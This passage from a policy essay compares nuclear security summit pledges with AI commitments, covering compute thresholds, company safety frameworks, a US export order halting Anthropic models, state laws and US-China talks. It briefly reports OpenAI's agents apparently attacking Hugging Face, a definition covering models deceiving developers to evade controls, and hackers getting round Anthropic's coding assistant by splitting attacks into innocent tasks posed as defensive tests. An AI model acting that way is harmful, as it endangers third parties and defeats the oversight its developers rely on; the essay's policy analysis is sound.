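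Some governments have also made one-off promises, which are more like the nuclear removals. The first summits encouraged Britain and the United States to set up AI safety institutes. That promise is kept once an institute exists, although its staff need new tests for AI models every year.

Revising thresholds would keep pledges more precise. If governments cut a compute threshold threefold a year but efficiency improved tenfold a year, the threshold would be about eleven times too high after two years. Annual corrections based on new evidence would limit that error to about threefold. But each cut would cover more developers. At 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, the sixfold figure in the table, the threshold would cover several Chinese open-weight models that a 10^26 threshold leaves out, so governments would need the consent of more companies and probably of China. The threshold may not have to fall that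 fast, since an ability is less dangerous once defenders have had time to prepare for it.

Governments could instead cover whichever ten models are the most capable at the time. That rule would never need revising, but it would drop a dangerous model as soon as ten more capable ones existed. If a compute threshold only decides which developers must follow the testing procedures, errors in setting it lead to unnecessary or missed tests rather than misplaced bans.

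Regular scientific updates would make pledges easier to revise, because governments would start from the same figures. A pledge could also refer to the latest expert assessment. For example, it could cover any model that the experts think could help novices make biological weapons, so its meaning would keep up with the technology. But governments wouldn't know in advance what they had promised, and some would probably refuse to let a panel decide. Experts also can't remove the uncertainty. Epoch AI changed the method behind its index in November 2026, so even the figures governments share may need restating.

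When AI summits were meant to take place about every six months, Velasco and colleagues compared that schedule with two kinds of annual summit. They recommended a main summit each year and a smaller meeting in between, where technical experts and ministers from a core group of countries would check progress on earlier pledges and discuss an interim report on the science. They acknowledged that this could create a two-tier system, and that frequent meetings are hard on countries with fewer officials to send.

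More frequent meetings also leave less time to carry out promises. The two years between nuclear summits were long enough for Ukraine to ship its HEU to Russia. But if algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 2.4 in six months, and by about eleven in the sixteen months between New Delhi and Geneva. An interim meeting would let governments correct a threshold while the error was still small, provided leaders or ministers had already authorized their officials to change it.

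## Who can keep a promise when companies own the technology?

A leader who promised to remove highly enriched uranium usually had the power to do it. State institutes held much of the civilian stock, and anyone else who held it needed the state's permission. Private companies own most frontier AI, so the firmest promises of the AI summits came from companies. Companies have kept those promises less well than governments kept theirs on nuclear material, and four of the largest have since weakened their promises to pause. But governments can still take control by law. In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer.

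### The state's duty to guard nuclear material

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, the main treaty on guarding such material, opened for signature in 1980 and took effect in 1987. It dealt mostly with material in international transport. In 2005 its members agreed on an amendment extending it to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use, storage and transport. A state that accepts the amendment must set up and maintain a system to protect the nuclear material and facilities under its jurisdiction, according to World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force*.

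A state needs laws to protect nuclear material and an authority to enforce them, and it must apply twelve basic principles, according to a European Commission text on EU Monitor. Principle A makes the state responsible for setting up, running and maintaining the whole system. Under another principle, the state should make licence holders primarily responsible for protecting their own sites. So a company or university may pay for the fence and hire the guards, but the government writes the rules and can take away the licence. In the amendment's preamble, published by the UK government, states recognise that whichever state possesses military material is responsible for it.

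The amendment could take effect only once two-thirds of the convention's members had accepted it. When the convention had 142 members, only 35 had done so, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CPPNM and Amendment*. Leaders at the nuclear summits urged one another to ratify it, but it took effect only in May 2016, five weeks after the last summit, and 50 members had still not accepted it. The leaders were therefore not acting under the amendment. They could keep their promises because their states already owned the material or licensed whoever held it.

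Even Obama had trouble keeping promises that went beyond his powers. His government wanted to ratify the amendment, but Congress first had to change American criminal law, and the United States did not ratify it until July 2015. By then American engineers had removed highly enriched uranium from about ten countries, which required money from Congress but no new law.

### Private operators and universities

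Universities and private companies held some nuclear material. Private companies own most American power reactors, but these run on LEU, which the summits hardly dealt with. Several American universities had run research reactors on HEU, but the US energy department supplied the fuel and took it back after use, so a university could not have kept it against the government's wishes. The reactors at MIT and the University of Missouri still used HEU when the summits ended because engineers had not yet developed a suitable LEU fuel for them.

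Private ownership mattered more for the medical isotopes that Belgium, France and the Netherlands had promised to produce without HEU by 2015. The producers had to redesign their processes while still supplying hospitals. The privately owned Dutch plant finished about two years late, and the Belgian producer took longer. Technical difficulty probably explains as much of the delay as ownership does. Still, this was one of the few precise summit promises that depended on suppliers with customers to serve, and those suppliers missed the deadline.

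Nuclear executives also held industry summits alongside the leaders' meetings and issued joint statements. Those statements supported the governments' work, but the widely reported removals of nuclear material came from national pledges.

### Who owns the computing power

According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), companies owned less than 40 percent of the total computing performance of large AI clusters in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025. The share owned by government bodies and universities fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent. The paper puts clusters in a separate mixed category if their owners came from both sectors, or if a government paid more than a quarter of the cost of a private project.

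The private share may be even higher, because companies publish less about their machines than public owners do. A government without its own cluster can still often rent time on a private one, but that gives it no say over what the owner does with the rest of the machine.

A company can also refuse its own government. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. It is hard to imagine the Japan Atomic Energy Agency refusing to give up its plutonium after Abe promised Obama that Japan would do so.

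### What the companies promised in Seoul

At the Bletchley summit, four leading developers agreed to let the British government's AI institute test their models before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given the institute pre-release access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

The leaders and the companies made separate promises in Seoul a month later. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the text, which opens with their "common dedication" to international cooperation and dialogue on AI, a promise so general that it would be hard to catch a government breaking it.

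The companies' promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, were more specific. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text and lists the first sixteen signatories. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu.ai (China). 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia had joined by February 2025.

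Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models, including before release. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and say what it would do if a model reached one. If it could not keep risks below the thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". It would also publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025 to show how it was doing all this.

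The companies that made the Seoul commitments controlled the models, so their promises were about their own conduct, like a government's pledge about its own uranium. In that respect, the commitments were closer to nuclear summit pledges than a president's promise about someone else's models would have been.

But the companies kept a lot of freedom. They chose their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". They could withhold sensitive commercial information if publishing it would do more harm than good, and they could change their approach as the science developed, as long as they published their reasons. An HEU pledge left much less room for interpretation, because uranium containing 30 percent uranium-235 counted as highly enriched no matter who made the pledge.

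### How many companies kept the promise?

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, checked the first sixteen signatories when the deadline passed in February 2025. It found that most, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had missed at least one part of the promise, according to EIN Presswire's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

Things had improved somewhat by the end of that year, when twelve companies had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). So about 60 percent had kept the most basic part of the promise a year and a half after Seoul. Governments had carried out about 80 percent of the 2010 nuclear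 pledges in a little under two years, even though shipping uranium abroad is surely harder than publishing a document. The two sets of promises are too different for a close comparison.

According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the companies without a framework were 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI on its devices. Inflection had lost two founders and most of its staff to Microsoft before it signed, so its missing framework probably makes little difference. Zhipu's matters more, because the company, now called Z.ai, developed GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks. The Technology Innovation Institute belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, so state ownership doesn't guarantee compliance either.

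It is harder to judge whether the published frameworks are any good. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve of them on how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks, using 65 weighted criteria that drew on older safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. They also found the commitments so vague that outsiders often could not predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word.

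The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published a broader review in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents and a survey that five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, including safety frameworks.

| Company | Signed the commitments | Safety framework | Grade for frameworks |
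|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Published, mostly in practice | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | Published, partly in practice | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Published, partly in practice | C |
| Meta | Yes | Published, mostly in practice | C− |
| xAI | Yes | Published, partly in practice | D |
| Z.ai | Yes | Not published | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | Not published | D− |
| Mistral | Yes | Not published | F |
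| DeepSeek | No | Not published | F |

More than two years after Seoul, two of the seven signatories in the table still had no published framework, and the other two of the nine companies had never signed. The ratings of how closely companies follow their frameworks rely partly on the companies' own survey answers, which the institute could not check independently. The institute has also campaigned for stricter limits on AI, so some readers will suspect its panel of marking harshly. Whether a framework exists is much easier to check, and the institute's findings on that agree with METR's.

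The institute also asked who inside a company could enforce a framework. OpenAI's leadership can override the company's own Safety Advisory Group, and at Google DeepMind it was unclear which body could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before any AI summit. The company promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. A rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

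According to METR's *Published company policies*, Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy since 2023, five of them in 2026. Frequent revision can be a good sign, since safety methods change quickly, and most updates probably improved details. But the policy also contains the company's most important promise, which Anthropic can change in the same way as its methods.

Anthropic probably didn't break the wording of the Seoul commitments, which allow a company's approach to evolve if the company explains why. It also argued that if a careful company stops while less careful ones continue, the world may be no safer. That is a reasonable worry, but Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, and the original pledge was meant to hold when keeping it became difficult.

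The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and that some of the companies made their promises depend on what competitors did. Its expert panel still gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+.

Governments also break promises, as Belarus did over its highly enriched uranium (HEU). But once Argentina had diluted its last HEU, a new government could not easily have reversed the decision without an enrichment plant. An AI company can restart a paused training run as soon as it changes its policy.

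### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on what the White House called "super intelligence". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes its four layers of control. First, each company monitors its models during training and use for risks such as help with cyber attacks or biological and chemical weapons, and hacking that nobody intended. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the response.

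Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties or penalties, and no government agency supervises it. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on the same day the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

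The accord got deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the companies again. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, the companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls and "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

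This is closer to a good nuclear pledge than most AI summit promises are. Anyone will be able to ask in January whether Meta has hired an auditor. Judging the audit will be harder, because the accord does not name the auditors or set technical standards for what they must test. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the four layers also contain no promise to withhold a dangerous model.

Trump signed the AI accord, but the companies have to carry it out. When Obama and Abe signed their statement on the Tokai reactor, their own governments took on the work and the expense. In the AI accord, Trump promised almost nothing about what his own government would do. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing".

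### When the government stopped a model

A government can restrict technology that a company owns. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that a particular export needs a licence. The letter covered Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards that the company had released to the public days earlier. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

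Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening because it saw no other way to comply, Fortune (2026) reported. The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The department later imposed similar restrictions on OpenAI's Sol model, according to the Future of Life Institute.

A single department stopped two frontier models within a day, using powers it already had. That is faster than any removal at the nuclear summits, and strong evidence that governments have some control over private AI. Mayer Brown called it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and to access to them. But the government didn't publish its order, and export controls are an awkward tool for AI safety because they depend on who is using a model and where. Under this order, giving a French scientist at Anthropic access was a legal problem, but giving an American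 criminal access was not.

Anthropic itself said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). A company that hopes to avoid another sudden order has an interest in such a process, but it would also help a leader make a credible promise. Other governments could prepare for a rule they knew about in advance.

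The order worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled or rented. Had Anthropic published the weights, the same order could have stopped new downloads from the company but not the use of existing copies. The order also depended on Anthropic being American. Foreign governments with customers or scientists who relied on Fable 5 had no say in the decision, and none of them could have issued an equivalent order.

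### Laws in Europe, America and China

The European Union has the broadest published powers over companies based elsewhere. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

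Companies can show that they comply with the act by signing a voluntary code of practice. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined, according to the Future of Life Institute. Meta must still obey the act. Under the code, companies report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The Commission has had its powers for only four months, so it is too early to say how firmly it will use them. A company could also leave the European market and keep developing the same model at home.

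US states have moved ahead of Congress. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to a million dollars per violation. The law gives legal force to part of what the companies promised in Seoul. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Future of Life Institute lists Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws on frontier AI that are in force or forthcoming.

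California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give it 72 hours. Both require a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition of a critical incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model's deception of its developer to get around its controls also counts if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents' attack on Hugging Face in July injured nobody, so it may not have qualified unless the agents also deceived OpenAI in that way.

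Companies may also be slow to adapt to the reporting rules. In the spring of 2026, months after California's law took effect, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that it had no written requirement to notify any external body of incidents.

The California law also leaves the content of the framework largely to the company. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, much as the Seoul commitments allow. The state attorney general can therefore punish a company for ignoring its framework, but not for weakening it. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge while the law was in force.

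China's government has more direct control over what its companies offer the public. Since August 2023, companies whose public chatbots could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Officials can block a service from launching. The assessments have focused largely on content, including political content, and the rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

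None of the three Chinese signatories had published the framework it promised in Seoul, but that is weak evidence about whether Beijing could make them follow rules on dangerous models. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Z.ai for leaving its strategy on extreme risks entirely to government guidance. That deference could be useful for an international agreement. If Xi Jinping promised that Chinese companies would test whether their models could help people make biological weapons, he could probably make them do it, though foreigners might struggle to confirm that they had.

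### What a leader could promise now

An American president could promise that the government would test every frontier model from an American company before release and block any that failed. The June order suggests that he could already enforce much of this through export controls, at least against companies that keep their weights secret. A more lasting promise would need an act of Congress. Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules for large training runs, and a successor could just as easily revoke a promise based on Trump's orders.

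The European Commission could promise to evaluate every new frontier model on sale in Europe within a fixed number of weeks and to report the results at the next summit. It has the legal power to do this but would need enough skilled staff. A head of government in a country with no frontier developer can promise less about the models themselves, but could still promise to report incidents in public services, fund a testing institute, or set conditions on government contracts and domestic data centres.

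No leader can promise what a foreign company will do with its own models at home, or what will happen to model weights that are already public. The nuclear summits had an equivalent problem with Russia's military stocks and left those stocks out. If AI summits left out American and Chinese companies, they would leave out most frontier AI. The American and Chinese governments therefore matter far more to an AI summit than any one country did to the removal of civilian highly enriched uranium.

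Governments and companies could also make paired promises. A company would state what it will test for and when it will stop, and its home government would promise to make that statement enforceable by a certain date and to allow changes only with a regulator's agreement. The isotope producers worked under a similar arrangement, in which governments set the date and the producers had to change their plants. The producers missed the date but eventually stopped using HEU.

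Geneva's choice of ministers over presidents may matter less for this kind of promise than for promises to remove uranium. The ministers responsible for AI are likely to know their countries' laws well, and many useful promises would involve enforcing or amending those laws. But a minister, like a president, would have to get any new law through the legislature after going home, as Obama had to with Congress.

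## What would states have to give up, and could rivals do it together?

Countries that gave up highly enriched uranium (HEU) around the time of the nuclear summits lost very little. Most could replace it with a safer fuel or no longer needed it, and the United States often paid for its removal. Countries would give up far more by holding back on frontier AI, because businesses and armies both want the technology, and a country that slowed down alone could fall behind a rival. But rivalry also ended much of the nuclear security work between the United States and Russia, although both feared the same terrorists. And because frontier AI is concentrated in the United States and China, fewer governments would need to agree. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to warn each other of incidents, but they have put little else in writing.

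### Old fuel with a substitute

A research reactor is mainly a source of neutrons, and its output depends on how much uranium-235 is packed into a small core. Weapons-grade HEU is about 93 percent uranium-235, while the LEU used in research reactors is just under 20 percent. To replace HEU with LEU, engineers have to fit nearly five times as much uranium into the same space. The American conversion programme, which began in 1978, therefore concentrated on denser fuels. A uranium silicide fuel that American regulators approved in 1988 holds up to 4.8 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre. That is enough to replace HEU fuel containing about 1 gram per cubic centimetre, and most research reactors needed no more.

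In early 2016 a committee of the US National Academies counted 74 civilian research reactors that still used highly enriched uranium (HEU) or planned to. The reactors at MIT and the University of Missouri were still waiting for a suitable low-enriched uranium (LEU) fuel because their very compact, powerful cores need a metal fuel about three times as dense as existing LEU fuel.

Keeping HEU is also expensive. The IAEA recommends its strictest level of protection, category I, for at least 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in fresh HEU or 2 kilograms of plutonium. LEU never falls into that category. At the 2016 summit, Switzerland announced that it had removed all its plutonium and 2.2 kilograms of HEU, leaving it with no category I material, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* (2016).

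The United States made removal even cheaper. Under a 1996 policy, it took back spent fuel it had supplied to foreign research reactors. Richer countries paid a fee, and the United States covered the cost for poorer ones. Operators who sent fuel back also got rid of radioactive waste they would otherwise have had to store. The American removal programme, which dealt with radioactive sources as well as uranium, cost about half a billion dollars a year at its peak, a small sum for a government that had made preventing nuclear terrorism a priority.

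Governments were less willing to give up material they still wanted. Japan sent away 331 kilograms of plutonium from Tokai, less than 1 percent of its roughly 48 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of which was stored in Britain and France. It kept the rest, which it planned to use as reactor fuel. The Nuclear Threat Initiative complained that the summits only encouraged states to keep their separated plutonium to a minimum "consistent with national requirements", which each state could define for itself.

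### The 83 percent

About 83 percent of the world's roughly 2,000 tonnes of weapons-usable nuclear material was in military hands, and international security arrangements did not cover that share. The other 340 tonnes or so were civilian, so even the 3.8 tonnes that officials credited to the removal effort were only about 1 percent of the civilian material.

Before the last summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative tried to get countries with military stocks of nuclear material to make a joint pledge. Several refused, although they would only have had to say that the security of this material was important and describe what each was doing to improve it. The United States and Britain described their own measures, and Pakistan said it had secured its material in "all places", which may have been meant to include its weapons. The summit's action plans left out military material.

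Naval fuel shows how much states' choices depend on what they would have to give up. American submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, which can power a reactor for the whole life of the ship. In 2016 the United States announced that it would study whether LEU could replace it. Two years later the secretaries of the navy and energy told Congress that the work wasn't worth pursuing, because an LEU reactor would cost more and perform worse. The United States had pressed other countries to convert their research reactors, but it decided against converting its own submarines. It had a reasonable argument for treating them differently, since thieves are much less likely to get hold of fuel inside a submarine than fuel on a university campus, but converting would also have meant more expensive and less capable submarines.

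### What restraint on AI would cost

For states, frontier AI is more like the nuclear submarine than the research reactor. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, largely on data centres and chips, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). That is 77 percent more than the year before, about 0.6 percent of world output, and well over a thousand times the yearly cost of the American uranium removal programme. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their spending plans. Investors expect the companies to use this equipment, and a leader who promised to leave much of it idle would face strong opposition at home.

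AI also has far more users than research reactors ever had. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) estimated that more than 1.2 billion people had used AI tools within three years of their arrival. Business use is more modest. In *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that only 37 percent of surveyed companies saw any effect on profits, the same as a year earlier.

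These business figures suggest that restraint would cost the economy less today than the investment implies. But governments are more likely to act on what they expect AI to become, and companies are spending on the same expectation. A pledge could slow the next generation of models and leave today's tools in place. People would then give up the benefits they expected from the new models, but those benefits are hard to estimate and easy to exaggerate.

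Armies want AI too. War on the Rocks (2026), an American publication on defence, lists military uses that include analysing intelligence, recommending targets and steering driverless vehicles. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan makes AI central to its aim of leading in science and technology, so neither government would regard it as surplus.

### Harm through ordinary access

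Hundreds of millions of people use electricity from nuclear power stations without going near the fuel, but people who use an AI model have direct access to its abilities. A model that helps a programmer find a weakness in her company's software can also help a thief find it.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, whom it believed to be working for the Chinese state, had used its coding assistant against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. They did this without stealing the model, by breaking the work into innocent-looking tasks and telling the assistant it was carrying out defensive tests. Anthropic closed the accounts but kept selling the assistant, because the same product was useful to its other customers.

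That case involved no stock of dangerous material that a government could have shipped abroad. If one user in a million wanted to do serious harm, 1.2 billion users would include about 1,200 such people. Most of them would lack the skill or patience to do much, even with help, but a company has to keep looking for them among everyone else every day. A country can stop guarding a building once it has removed its last HEU, but a company that blocks one hacker still has to watch for the next. A pledge to prevent misuse is therefore a promise of permanent work.

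The nuclear comparison fits AI best when the dangerous ability is rare. If only one or two unreleased models can carry out a particular kind of attack, their developers hold something closer to a small stock of nuclear material, at least until others catch up. Once an ability is in ordinary products, a government could remove the danger only by withdrawing those products from everyone.

### When one state's pledge helps its rival

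The nuclear summits aimed to keep nuclear material from terrorists, so a state that gave up its highly enriched uranium made its neighbours safer without weakening itself against them. Restraint on AI can also make everyone safer, but it may give an advantage to a rival that does not hold back.

A simple example with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose two states, A and B, each have something dangerous. If either gives it up, both gain 3 points from being safer, and the state that gives it up loses 1 point. For old HEU, those are the only gains and losses. For frontier AI, suppose also that if only one state holds back, it loses a further 4 points of military and economic strength and the other gains 4. The table gives the results for A, and B's are the same with the roles reversed.

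| What the states do | A's result with old HEU | A's result with frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 5 | 5 |
| Only A holds back | 2 | −2 |
| Only B holds back | 3 | 7 |
| Neither holds back | 0 | 0 |

A does better by giving up its old HEU whatever B does (5 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 0). Frontier AI is what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by carrying on whatever the other does (7 rather than 5, or 0 rather than −2), so both carry on and get 0, although each would get 5 if neither did.

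More generally, let *s* be the safety each state gains when one of them holds back, *c* the cost to the state that does so, and *a* the advantage that passes to its rival. A should then hold back on its own whenever

*s* − *c* > *a*.

In the AI column *s* − *c* is 2 and *a* is 4, so A carries on. If A's leaders thought the danger twice as great, *s* would be 6 and A would hold back even alone. So leaders who disagree about how dangerous AI is will also disagree about whether they are in a dilemma. The advantage *a* also depends on the kind of restraint. A state that makes its companies refuse to help customers design pathogens gives its rival almost no advantage, whereas a state that halts all large training runs may give its rival a large one.

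The example assumes that one state's restraint makes the world somewhat safer even if the other carries on. That seems right for cyber crime but may be wrong for loss of control, which a single careless developer anywhere could cause. Suppose instead that each state gains 6 points of safety if both hold back and nothing otherwise, with the other numbers unchanged. If B holds back, A now gets 5 by holding back too and only 4 by carrying on, so it has no reason to cheat. If B carries on, A gets −5 by holding back and 0 by carrying on too. In this case each state would keep an agreement as long as it could tell that the other was keeping it, so good inspection might be enough to sustain one.

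Rivals also deal with each other more than once. In the AI column of the table, a state that cheats gets 7 instead of 5 until the other notices and stops holding back, after which both get 0. Let *d* be how much a state values the next round compared with the present one, and *n* the number of rounds before the other notices. Keeping the agreement pays if

*d*^*n* > 2/7.

If B notices cheating after one round, A needs to value the next round at only 29 percent of the present one to keep the agreement. If B takes two rounds to notice, the figure is 53 percent, and if B takes three, it is 66 percent. Agreements between rivals are therefore easier to keep when cheating is detected quickly, and the difficulty of measuring a past training run matters more between rivals than among friends. But if a lead gained in one round could settle the contest permanently, A would have no later rounds to lose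 by cheating. Trump's remark about winning suggests he may see the contest that way.

### A shared enemy was not enough

The shared threat of terrorism was not enough to keep the United States and Russia from ending most of their cooperation on nuclear security after 2014. Both had suffered terrorist attacks, including the 2004 seizure of a school in Beslan, Russia, in which more than 300 people died. American specialists had worked at Russian nuclear sites since the 1990s, installing fences, cameras and radiation detectors. But in December 2014, with relations at their worst in decades because of Ukraine, Russian officials told the Americans that most of this work would end in the new year, saying Russia could pay for its own security.

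In October 2016 Russia also suspended an agreement with the United States under which each country was to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium, and ended another to study converting Russian research reactors to LEU. President Vladimir Putin's government blamed unfriendly American actions, and there is little sign that it had stopped worrying about terrorists.

Russia continued some cooperation, though. In September 2016, two years after the quarrel over Ukraine began, Poland shipped its last HEU to Russia with American help. CSIS notes that two years after the last summit, Russia was also still active in the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which it chaired jointly with the United States. CSIS attributes this partly to the shared leadership, because Russians saw the summits as an American project. The partnership paused its work after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine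 in 2022.

The first cooperation to end had put American experts inside Russian nuclear sites, where they could learn things Russia wanted to keep secret. Returning old Soviet fuel from Poland to Russia revealed nothing and didn't change the balance between Russia and the United States. So the payoff example probably describes the Russian case better than the usual contrast does. Even on nuclear security, rivals could work together only where neither lost any strength, and a quarrel about something else was enough to end much of the rest. An AI agreement with inspections inside data centres would be more like the work at the Russian sites than the shipment from Poland.

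### Two countries instead of fifty

When the nuclear summits began, 32 states held weapons-usable material, and thieves could have targeted any of them. Far fewer states matter for frontier AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimated that in early 2025 about 75 percent of the computing performance in its dataset was in the United States and 15 percent in China. The leading developers are in the same two countries.

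Negotiations between only the United States and China would be easier in some ways. They would not need a communiqué that fifty other governments have to accept, each has only one main rival to watch, and neither could escape notice among many others if it broke its word. The United States and the Soviet Union reached most of their nuclear arms agreements bilaterally. But the United States and China have the most to lose to each other, whereas the nuclear summits needed cooperation from many states that each had little to lose. An agreement between the two would cover most frontier AI, but it would be much harder to get than Chile's agreement to give up its 18 kilograms of HEU.

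### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held one round of talks on AI under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials argued that such talks would give Washington valuable information about Chinese advances and weaknesses, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). That is a good argument to make to American sceptics, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to reveal less.

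On 20 September, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each country warn the other of serious AI incidents. The Americans kept their chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue between the two countries and said it took place within their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

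Trump and Xi endorsed the idea during Xi's visit to Washington a few days later. According to China's account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two sides would discuss the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next round of talks in November and set up a channel for incidents. The White House announced the same plans but called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

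War on the Rocks describes these steps as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary arrangements that help rivals avoid accidents and misunderstandings. They include no verification or enforcement, and they wouldn't slow AI development in either country or change the balance between them. The best-known precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent dangerous incidents between their ships. Such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, Russia announced that it would stop giving other European states information about its armed forces under one such agreement.

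In the payoff example, a warning channel would have a very small *a*. A government that reports a runaway system gives away some information about its technology but keeps the technology. That is probably why the two sides could agree on a channel while they were still disagreeing about chips.

By the middle of November, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government can pass on only what it knows. OpenAI took a week to work out that its own agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face, so Washington could hardly have warned Beijing any sooner. A channel for AI incidents therefore depends on how quickly companies find out what their systems have done and report it, which was much less of a problem for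 a missile hotline.

### What happened in November

Before a trip to China, Bessent said the dialogue would go forward in Shenzhen, where Trump was to meet Xi. The two sides would share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up the direct channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The presidents met there on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in major military actions, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

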